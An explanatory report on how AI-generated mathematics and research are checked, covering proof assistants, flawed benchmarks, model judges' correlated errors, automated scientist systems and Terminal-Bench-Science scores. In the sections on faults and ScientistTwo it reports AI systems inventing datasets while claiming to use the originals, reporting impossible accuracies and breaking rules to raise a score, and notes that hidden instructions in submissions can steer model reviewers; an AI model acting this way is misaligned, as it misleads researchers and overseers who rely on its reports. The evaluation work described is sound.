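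The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. This is not evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

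Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. Alpöge says he has not mastered all the mathematics around it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation for other mathematicians. Until people understand the argument, they know that the hypothesis is true but have few new ideas to use elsewhere.

The Navier–Stokes results are less settled. The question is whether a smooth flow can reach a point where some quantity becomes infinite. OpenAI's September proof shows that this can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours and is about 230,000 lines long. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said the problem "has apparently been settled", but "the Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the version without a force.

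Lean cannot check whether OpenAI's formal statement faithfully captures the informal claim, and Liu reports a dispute over this. By late September, two other groups had written papers about the construction. Both assumed the proof was correct, so their papers show interest in the result but add no evidence for it.

On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of breakdown without an outside force, along with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. According to Liu, nobody had checked it independently when the notes appeared in November, and the two had not released the numerical part of the proof. The Lean library can't confirm the result without that part.

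In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of results, from a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error, and fourteen were revised. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate could be much higher, because few people could have read more than a handful by then. The number of attempts also matters for the unverified manuscripts, because selecting the attempts that look successful will include convincing mistakes along with correct proofs.

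### Tests for software

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If every test of a program that finds the median of a list uses an odd number of entries, the program can pass them all and still mishandle even-length lists. A formal proof that the program is correct would cover lists of every length, but few programmers write such proofs, partly because it is hard to state exactly what a large program should do.

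Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A system receives a description of a fault, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A test might, for example, require an exact error message that the description never mentions.

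OpenAI chose these problems because models had failed them, so flawed tests are probably less common in the whole set. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model can pass an unfair test by reproducing the original fix it saw in training, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect memorization.

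A newer and harder set, SWE-bench Pro, has similar problems. In another audit in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. SWE-bench Verified had faults even though people had screened it by hand, so even carefully prepared tests need repeated checks.

If a test wrongly rejects a good program, the search may find another, but if it wrongly accepts one kind of program, the search can keep producing that kind because the error doesn't lower the score.

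A language model can also read code and look for faults that no test covers. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise a 2026 study by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, *Verifying the Verifiers*, in which automatic reviewers looked for faults planted in research projects. The reviewers found nearly all the execution failures when they were given logs from running the code. They were worse at noticing when a paper's description did not match its code. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, agents that reviewed students' data analyses reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

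Both studies suggest that model reviewers are better at catching faults that leave direct evidence, such as a crash recorded in a log, than at noticing that an analysis answers the wrong question. To notice that, a reviewer has to work out what the right question was.

### Language models as judges of proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and translating one into Lean can take a lot of work. A language model can check a proof without translation, but much less reliably than Lean can check a translated one.

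A large screening of open problems shows how much less. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, went through 700 problems listed as open in a collection based on the work of Paul Erdős. The screening flagged 212 candidate solutions, and experts graded 200 of them:

| Result of the grading | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
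| Correct, but not a meaningful answer | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the graded candidates were wrong, although they had passed the automatic screening. A correct proof may still not be meaningful, for example if it relies on a reading of the problem that makes it trivial. People must likewise check that a statement written in Lean matches the intended problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of the 13 meaningful answers appeared to be new and eight were already in the literature.

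The screening dates from early 2026, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. The model was still useful as a first filter for the experts who did the judging, because grading 200 candidates is easier than working on 700 open problems.

The design of the harness can make model judges more reliable. Liu describes Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. The writer keeps its notes between attempts, but each attempt gets a new referee that sees only the proof and its references. Without this separation, a model that has just argued for a step is likely to accept it again. The referee lists errors and gaps, and the cycle repeats until the list is empty. On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes.

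A related tool, OSVerify, divides refereeing between agents. One proposes possible errors and another tries to confirm each one, so the first can flag anything doubtful without giving the user many false alarms. In one number theory manuscript, three leading models found no error in 12 rounds of review, but OSVerify found one. Liu also reports that in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked.

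These results are selected cases from the circle of researchers who built the tools. A fair measurement would also include correct proofs, to show how often OSVerify falsely reports an error. It would distinguish easily repaired slips from errors that invalidate the main result.

Proof assistants can't determine whether a correct proof is new. Liu gives the example of Erdős Problem 397, which a model appeared to have solved in January 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which 18 models often judged novelty correctly but gave sound reasons much less often. In another test, automatic scores detected copied or paraphrased claims better than claims whose parts were spread across several earlier papers. A novelty check may also miss an earlier source because it searched the wrong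 collection.

### The Automated Reviewer

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the Automated Reviewer, built to quickly grade the output of The AI Scientist, an end-to-end system whose papers also went to human reviewers. A language model writes five reviews of a paper, following the guidelines of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The model then acts as the chair, reading the reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

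Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer by comparing its decisions with those of another conference, ICLR. It agreed with ICLR's decisions on 65% of papers from 2017 to 2024. A program that rejected every paper would have matched that rate, because ICLR rejects most papers, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A judge that rejects everything scores (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the accepted papers and rejected 55% of the rejected ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.69.

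For comparison, Yamada and colleagues used an experiment from NeurIPS in 2021, in which separate groups of people reviewed the same submissions. The scores are similar, but the errors behind them are not:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
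| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

The machine accepts 45% of the papers that the conference rejected, while people accept 17%. It rejects 17% of the papers that the conference accepted, while people reject 52%. The model might have seen the decisions on older papers during training, so the last row gives its score on papers from 2025, whose decisions it could not have seen. That score is slightly lower, so memory may have helped a little.

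Part of the difference between people and the machine comes from how strict they are. A stricter machine would wrongly accept fewer papers but wrongly reject more. The AUC, which measures how well a judge ranks papers regardless of where it sets the bar for acceptance, was 0.69 for the machine on the older papers and 0.65 on those from 2025, compared with 0.65 for people. People and the machine therefore seem about equally good at telling which papers to accept, and neither is very good at it.

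But the choice of threshold matters a great deal when most submissions are poor. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and 50 deserve acceptance. With the error rates for older papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of the good papers and 428 of the bad ones. Human reviewers would accept about 24 good papers and 162 bad ones. The Automated Reviewer would miss fewer good papers, but it would accept two and a half times as many papers overall, and more than 90% of those it accepted would be bad.

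In all these figures, "wrongly" means only that the judge disagreed with a conference's decision. The NeurIPS experiment shows that a second group of people would often have decided differently, so even a judge that always recognised the better paper would not get a perfect score.

Yamada and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers written with older and newer models, and the papers from newer models scored higher. This is a reasonable use for a lenient judge, because equal leniency towards both groups would largely cancel out. The comparison would still mislead if the newer models had mainly improved at writing convincing prose.

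Model judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Authors can manipulate a model reviewer by hiding text in a submission, such as an instruction to recommend acceptance. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in machine-written papers that had already passed automated review.

A judge that agrees well with experts on one quality may still be useless for judging another. In one benchmark discussed in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model's ratings of how innovative a method was had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the method performed. In another, literature surveys written by an automatic system scored 4.42 out of 5 for content, but only 1.97 out of 10 when a language model tried to answer specific questions from them. Likewise,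 the Automated Reviewer's agreement with conference decisions is not evidence that it can find a mistake in an experiment.

### Why nine model judges are worth about two

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail on the same items.

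A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r = 0 this gives n, and with r = 1 it gives 1, because every extra judge only repeats the first. For Kohli's panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps:

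| Judges | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

However many judges there are, the value can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the models had made their errors independently. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

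Using models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The strongest correlation was between models from Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Ten human labels were worth roughly four to six independent votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

Kohli's panel included models that were already old, such as GPT-4o, and the task was much simpler than reviewing a paper, so the exact figure may not carry over to newer models or harder tasks. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result. Ten models that anyone can download provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

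Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked three models to score 75 machine-written papers. The scores from Claude and Gemini had a rank correlation of 0.91, while GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with each of the others. The paper concludes that the strong agreement validates automatic review, but Claude and Gemini may agree because they share the same blind spots. Earlier versions of these two models were also the most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel. GPT-5.4 might even be the better judge. Ratings from human experts on some of the same papers would help to settle the question.

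The same reasoning applies to the Automated Reviewer's five reviews, which all come from one model. Combining them can average out random variation but is unlikely to correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The several kernels that checked the Riemann proof provide a better check, because separately written programs are less likely to contain the same bug and each follows exact rules.

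### Human reviewers and agents that repeat the work

Human reviewers are unreliable too, which makes model judges look much better by comparison. In controlled trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers noticed. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them, and training helped little. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because subtle errors are hard for all three to find.

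These trials and the conference comparison measure different abilities. A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still make a sensible decision about it, while a model that finds every wrong number may be unable to judge the paper's importance. The trials mostly concern medical papers, so the detection rate may differ in other fields.

Peer reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the work, which limits what they can find. For a 2018 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite, researchers picked 204 *Science* papers at random and requested the data and code behind them. They could reproduce the findings of 26% of the papers. The rest had passed peer review even though the researchers could not reproduce their findings. Those findings may still be correct, since the data may simply have been missing.

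Repeating calculations is tedious for people but suits agents well. In a 2026 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

Not every concern is an error, and the original authors might have good answers to some. Still, this is a more convincing use of a model as a judge than asking it for a score out of ten, because a physicist who doubts the agent's criticism can run its calculation instead of trusting its opinion.

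## Whole studies carried out by machines and submitted to reviewers

An end-to-end system produces a finished paper, which its makers can submit to the reviewers who judge people's work. The best-known test used The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university researchers. A first version appeared in 2024, and Yamada and colleagues described the complete project in *Nature* in March 2026. The AI Scientist works only on machine learning, where it can run every experiment on a computer.

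### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

Someone names a research area, and the system goes through four phases:

1. **Ideas.** A language model builds up a list of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. **Experiments.** The system writes and runs code, plots the results and keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal.
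3. **Writing.** It fills in a blank conference template section by section. It also searches for related papers over 20 rounds, and has to write a justification for each one it cites.
4. **Review.** The Automated Reviewer grades the result.

In the first version, a person also supplied a short working program that trained a known kind of model, and the system made changes to it. The later version writes its own code from scratch, and its experiments go through four stages:

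| Stage | What the system does | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Builds a simple version of the idea | A basic prototype runs |
| Tuning | Adjusts settings such as the speed of learning | Training settles down, and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Main experiments | Carries out the research plan | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablation studies | Removes or changes parts of the method to see what each contributes | The computing budget runs out |

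Each stage is a tree search. A language model writes a plan and a program for one experiment, and the system runs the program for up to an hour. The system marks the attempt as faulty if the program crashes or if a model that can read images finds the graphs unclear. The next attempt either repairs a faulty one or builds on one that worked. At the end of a stage, a model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next stage.

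Google's ERA compares programs by a computed score, but no such score exists for the quality of a study. The AI Scientist relies on a language model's judgments instead, so its search can only be as good as those judgments.

In one run, the system tested an idea for stopping image classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour. It made a set of handwritten digits whose colours revealed the answer, and tested whether slowing part of the learning helped. It then tuned how much to slow the learning, added sets of photographs, and finally varied parts of the method, such as the length of the warm-up period.

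### Three papers at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference and are easier to get into. This one, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects work on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that failed. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from a machine, but not which ones.

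One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept and 7 an accept. Sakana AI says it scored higher than 55% of the papers written by people. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as planned from the start, because the field had no rules yet for publishing such work. The other two papers did not reach the standard for acceptance.

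The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance, about two would be accepted on average, and one or none would be accepted 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three could therefore have come from papers about as good as the workshop's usual submissions or from rather worse ones. The team's own researchers judged that one of the three was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

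People had also filtered the outputs at each stage before choosing the three papers, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues point out that without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost.

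This is true, but it describes what the system can produce rather than what it usually produces. If one in ten of its papers would pass review, someone who could spot the good ones would need 30 papers to find three. Submitting only those three would give a success rate of 100%, even though only 10% of the system's papers would pass.

The check on the code matters most because it filtered out some of the faults that reviewers were least able to catch. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures, and a reviewer who reads only the paper would have trouble noticing one. This would be especially hard in the accepted paper, which reported a negative result, because a bug in the code can also make a good idea appear not to work.

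### Faults that reviewers of the text would miss

Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) independently tested the first version of The AI Scientist. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and its literature search classed well-known techniques as new. Those results are out of date because both the models and the software that runs them have changed, but later tests found problems that are harder to detect.

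The computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues tested the second version of The AI Scientist, which wrote the workshop paper, and another system, Agent Laboratory. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, they had added noise to the data, which made very high accuracy impossible. For example, if one label in ten is wrong at random, even a model that has learned the true pattern perfectly will match only about 90% of the labels. The AI Scientist still reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%. Both systems also seem to have sometimes invented a dataset, analyzed it, and stated in the paper that they had used the original one.

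A reviewer of such a paper would see a good result on a familiar dataset. The fault is visible only in the code and logs, so Shah proposes that journals and conferences inspect these too.

Another test, run by the makers of a rival system, is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents that system, reports that an automatic reviewer accepted none of 15 papers from The AI Scientist's second version, and gave them an average of 3.1 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness.

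Peer review is still better evidence than a developer's own demonstration. The reviewers are outsiders, and if the test is blind, they can't favor or penalize a paper because a machine wrote it. But they mostly judge whether a study is plausible, and a language model can write a plausible account of an experiment that went wrong. Acceptance shows that a paper looks like competent work in its field, but someone has to check the code or repeat the study to find out whether its results are true.

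### How much people helped

Undark reports that reviewers for an artificial intelligence conference in April 2025 accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, without knowing that Carl was a machine. People contributed to the papers to varying degrees, so this acceptance rate can't be compared with The AI Scientist's one out of three without knowing what those people did.

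At the other end of the range, a main conference accepted a paper that people had openly reworked. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. Its makers checked the results thoroughly, edited the manuscript and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it as a talk. They describe the paper as the work of human researchers who used a tool. Its acceptance is good evidence that the tool is useful, but provides hardly any evidence about what it could do unsupervised.

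*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports all five of its runs rather than a selection. A coding agent on a laptop chose its own question, did the study, and revised the paper after a model from another developer reran the analysis. Every run produced a paper, and outside AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level.

This removes the choice of which papers to show, but it also replaces human reviewers with models that read only the papers. A person can still influence the research a good deal by trying different versions of the one or two sentences that set the research area. Fujimura changed these sentences during 13 earlier development runs, and the agent's questions then shifted substantially.

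### ScientistTwo

ScientistTwo, which researchers at Google presented in September 2026, starts from much more than a research area. Each of its problems comes from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had already accepted, along with the paper's code and test data. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe how the system tries to improve on the published method:

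1. It lists the method's limitations and generates ideas for overcoming them, ranked by how new they seem.
2. It tries the top ideas on part of the data, drops the poor ones, adjusts the promising ones, and runs the survivors on all of it.
3. It uses the successes and failures to propose further ideas, then picks the best idea overall.
4. It removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which of them help.
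5. It drafts a paper. A model reviews the draft, and another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticism.
6. A last agent accepts the paper or sends the idea back for more work.

The system improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average.

In one typical case, ScientistTwo modified a published forecasting method that looks up similar stretches of past data and uses them to adjust a forecast. ScientistTwo's version splits those stretches into slow trends and fast details and weights each separately. Across seven datasets, the average squared error fell from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%, an improvement similar in size to those in many papers by people. The published method remained better on one of the seven datasets, which records electricity use.

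Some of the smaller gains may be luck. ScientistTwo picks the idea that performs best on the full data and reports its result on the same data, so chance can inflate the reported score, as it does when someone keeps the best of several noisy runs. In an audit of 49 of the papers, rerunning the code reproduced every reported score. This shows that the scores in those papers weren't invented, but rerunning the same code can also reproduce a lucky score.

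Before the makers added agents to repair such faults, the same audit found that 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code, about 1% of the references were invented, and one solution had raised its score by breaking the rules. After the repairs, the audit found none of these problems. But the repair agents look for the same kinds of fault as the audit does, so this result is little evidence that the papers are free of other kinds.

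Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced human reviewers to compare 33 of the machine's papers with accepted papers written by people. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal, the machine's papers scored 3.0 overall. They scored higher on the choice of baselines and test data (3.5) and slightly lower on the soundness of the method (2.9).

This is the best evidence in the paper, but it needs qualification. It is unclear from the main text whether the reviewers knew which papers came from the machine. The 33 papers cover only problems on which ScientistTwo succeeded, since its five failures on problems from the same conference produced no paper to review. The comparison also favours ScientistTwo because it started from the original researchers' work. They had to find a problem worth solving, build the tests and show that an approach worked.

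Most of the other evidence comes from two model reviewers. One, ScholarPeer, also reviews drafts inside ScientistTwo. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, played no part in the system's development. The table shows how many of 49 papers each would accept:

| Version of the paper | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 23 | 24 |
| After one round of review | 39 | 36 |
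| After two rounds | 46 | 34 |

The first round of review seems to have improved the papers, since both reviewers accepted many more of them. The second round raised acceptances only from the reviewer whose criticism the system was answering. The other reviewer's acceptances fell from 36 to 34, a change too small to mean much, but not a further improvement. For all 86 papers, the outside reviewer's acceptance rate of 72% is therefore more informative than ScholarPeer's 92%.

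In an analysis of 33 problems, the average cost was $3,765 and the average time was two and a half days. The conference those problems came from also had exactly 33 successes, so the average cost may not include failed attempts.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the system's makers, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no public release that would let others reproduce it. They note that ScientistTwo does its coding with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used for two papers that experts rejected in a separate comparison with human teams. They present the difference in results as an example of what a better harness can do, but the difference in tasks may explain as much of it, because ScientistTwo's problems come with data and a computable score, which open research questions lack.

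### The Purdue runs

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University went further and gave agents neither a score nor a specific problem. In September 2026 they reported on groups of ordinary coding agents that received a scope, such as a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and software and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. The agents mostly ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every result had to pass review by a new agent with no memory of the work.

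Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, as well as eight proposals for laboratory work on catalysts. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts, nine shared one long document, and 14 existed only as notes. Everything ran on one machine with subscriptions costing $800 a month. The same use would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered prices.

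The two researchers chose fields close to their own or their colleagues' work and decided which of the agents' candidate topics to turn into papers, but they supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

They are open about how little of the output they have been able to review:

| Part of the output | What has been established | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a Lean proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it says what the draft claims |
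| Results reviewed only by agents | A fresh agent accepted them | How often such agents miss errors |
| Drafts the two researchers have checked | They found no major scientific error | Whether errors remain |
| Catalyst proposals | The agents ranked some of the ideas | Whether any would work, since nobody has run the experiments |

Finding no major error is encouraging, but how much it means depends on how many drafts they checked. If they had checked ten drafts chosen at random, the true share with a major error could still be as high as about 26%. They expect the drafts to fare about as well as a batch of human submissions, with some needing major revision and some not surviving review.

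One case shows both the value and the limits of review by agents. In an optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan, a lower bound is a figure that no plan can cost less than. The agents wrote one program to calculate lower bounds and another to check them, and claimed verified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the checking program accepted some invalid steps. Once the checking program was fixed, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new series of runs verified 203.

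None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, and the agents found and corrected the fault without help. But a fresh agent should already have reviewed the first claim, so one such review is not enough.

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing all 53 items would take one person more than seven months, assuming three working days per item. They think three days is too few to check a full draft carefully. The backlog was also still growing because the agents kept working.

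Their main conclusion is that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research in fields like theirs. The runs make this plausible but can't establish it while most of the output is unreviewed. They do establish the narrower but still important claim that agents can choose their own problems within a field and write up results that two researchers in or near that field consider worth checking, faster than those researchers can check them.

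### Open problems taken from published papers

A backlog like this is easier to handle if each result answers a question someone has already asked. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers. Automatic grading selected 77 of its results, experts reviewed 15, and one result later turned out to be already known.

The other 62 results had passed only an automatic check, and that kind of check was a poor guide in the Erdős screening. The 15 reviewed results are better evidence, but they give the system's overall success rate only if they were a fair sample of the 77. Comparing 77 with 6,500 does not measure how often the system solves a problem either, because the grading could also have missed correct answers.

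*Bolzano* (2026) describes a similar system, which takes openly stated problems from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Its makers count only four results for papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading theory conference. They checked these carefully, and researchers whose papers had posed the problems verified them.

Those authors are unusually good reviewers because they know what would count as an answer and probably know who else has worked on the question. They can judge whether a solution is new as well as whether it is correct. But nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that the system had not marked as promising, so the approach still depends on machine selection and may have missed correct solutions.

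### 936 studies on alphaXiv

In the largest open-ended experiment so far, agents also did much of the reviewing. It ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers post and discuss papers before formal review. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, with code and data attached.

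The agents also exchanged almost 9,500 messages in 229 chats. They criticised one another's plans, repeated calculations after objections, and withdrew claims that proved wrong. One laboratory started a journal in which agents served as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers examined the code and reran experiments on the original data, which exposed errors that were not noticeable in the text. In this respect the journal was stricter than the ICLR workshop.

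To measure quality, the organisers had two AI judges score 202 of the studies and comparable recent papers by people, without telling the judges which were which:

| Quality (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' large lead in rigour may be partly real, since they had rerun much of their work. But they had also revised their studies in response to other agents' criticism before the AI judges scored them. As with ScientistTwo and ScholarPeer, a paper revised using one model's criticism may score higher with a similar model without being better science, so human experts might see a much smaller gap.

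People have a small lead in novelty and significance, but models judge both poorly. If the models' usual bias towards machine-written text affected the scores, the true lead is larger. The lead also fits the organisers' observation that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, even though people had set the general directions, supplied the computers and fixed the budgets.

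People also had to go through the studies afterwards to decide which results deserved attention. The organisers have released the manuscripts, code, data and reviews, so outside experts could rerun a random sample of the 936 studies and estimate how many hold up.

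## Benchmarks of research tasks

The alphaXiv studies are slow to judge because nobody knew the right answers in advance. A benchmark uses tasks that its builders can already solve, so a program can mark the results. One of the newest benchmarks is Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 computing tasks that scientists contributed from their own research.

### One task from prompt to score

In one of these tasks, an agent has to work out how 40 lakes of summer meltwater on the Greenland ice sheet drained. It receives satellite data for the melt season and the written rules that experts use to classify the lakes.

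1. The agent reads the prompt, the rules and the data.
2. It writes and runs code, for instance to measure how fast each lake shrank, and saves its 40 answers in a file.
3. A test program checks the file in a separate environment, so the agent can't see or change the test.
4. The attempt passes or fails as a whole. If the test required 36 correct answers, an agent with 35 would fail.
5. The benchmark's score is the percentage of all attempts that pass. Each model tries each of the 70 tasks three times, so each pass adds about half a percentage point.

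Building such tasks takes a lot of work. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the benchmark, reports that contributors proposed 920 tasks and only 70 made it into the first release. Reviewers check that the science is sound and that the test matches the instructions, a sensible precaution given that SWE-bench's tests rejected many correct programs. *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, which supports the project, also describes trial runs with a known solution and with an agent that tries to cheat.

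The reviewers also dropped tasks that leading models could already solve easily. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions set a target of 10–20% of tasks solved at release. A low score at launch therefore mostly reflects how the builders chose the tasks. Their method also disadvantages Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models they used to set the difficulty. If two equally good models each solve a random half of the candidate tasks, and the builders keep only the tasks that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 50%.

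### Scores in late 2026

Snorkel AI's October 2026 leaderboard can be compared with some of the developers' own figures. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's, and The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI's.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Leaderboard | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 10.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 22.4% | 22.4% |
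| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 63.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1% | 64.6% |

In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Its score would then be about 74% or 77%, depending on which of the two figures for GPT-6 Astra OpenAI used. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, which also shows the leaders on other benchmarks, still listed GPT-6 Astra in first place.

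The leaderboard lists a standard error of 3.2 points for GPT-6 Astra's score. That figure is correct only if all 210 attempts were independent, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If they always had the same result, there would effectively be only 70 independent attempts, and the standard error would be 5.6 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about five points over Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance.

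The gap between the two figures for Fable 5.1 is probably too large to be due to chance. Its safeguards, which pass flagged life science requests to Opus 5, may explain part of it. How testers treat such requests can greatly affect the score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the previous version scored 93% on a set of hard science questions when another model answered the ones it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

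But safeguards in the life sciences can't explain the whole gap. Fable 5.1 scored 39% on the benchmark's 19 life science tasks. To close the gap through those tasks alone, it would have needed about 85%, and even GPT-6 Astra scored only 60%. The two tests probably also differed in other settings.

The rise from 10.5% to 68.1% in just over three months probably overstates progress somewhat. The newest models were not used to set the tasks' difficulty, and the tasks are public, so developers can train models on similar work, which Terminal-Bench's call for contributions lists as an aim. But three other models released in September (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had the same advantages and scored below 16%, so most of the improvement is likely to be real. The cost per success (the cost of the whole test divided by the number of successes) also fell, from about $315 for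 Claude Fable 5 in June to about $35 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Papers and complete workflows

Other tests from 2026 gave much lower scores, but on older models. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three of them:

| Test | Task | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Reproduce a physics paper from start to finish | No agent succeeded | Older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| NatureBench | Match results from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals | Agents succeeded on a minority of tasks | Older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
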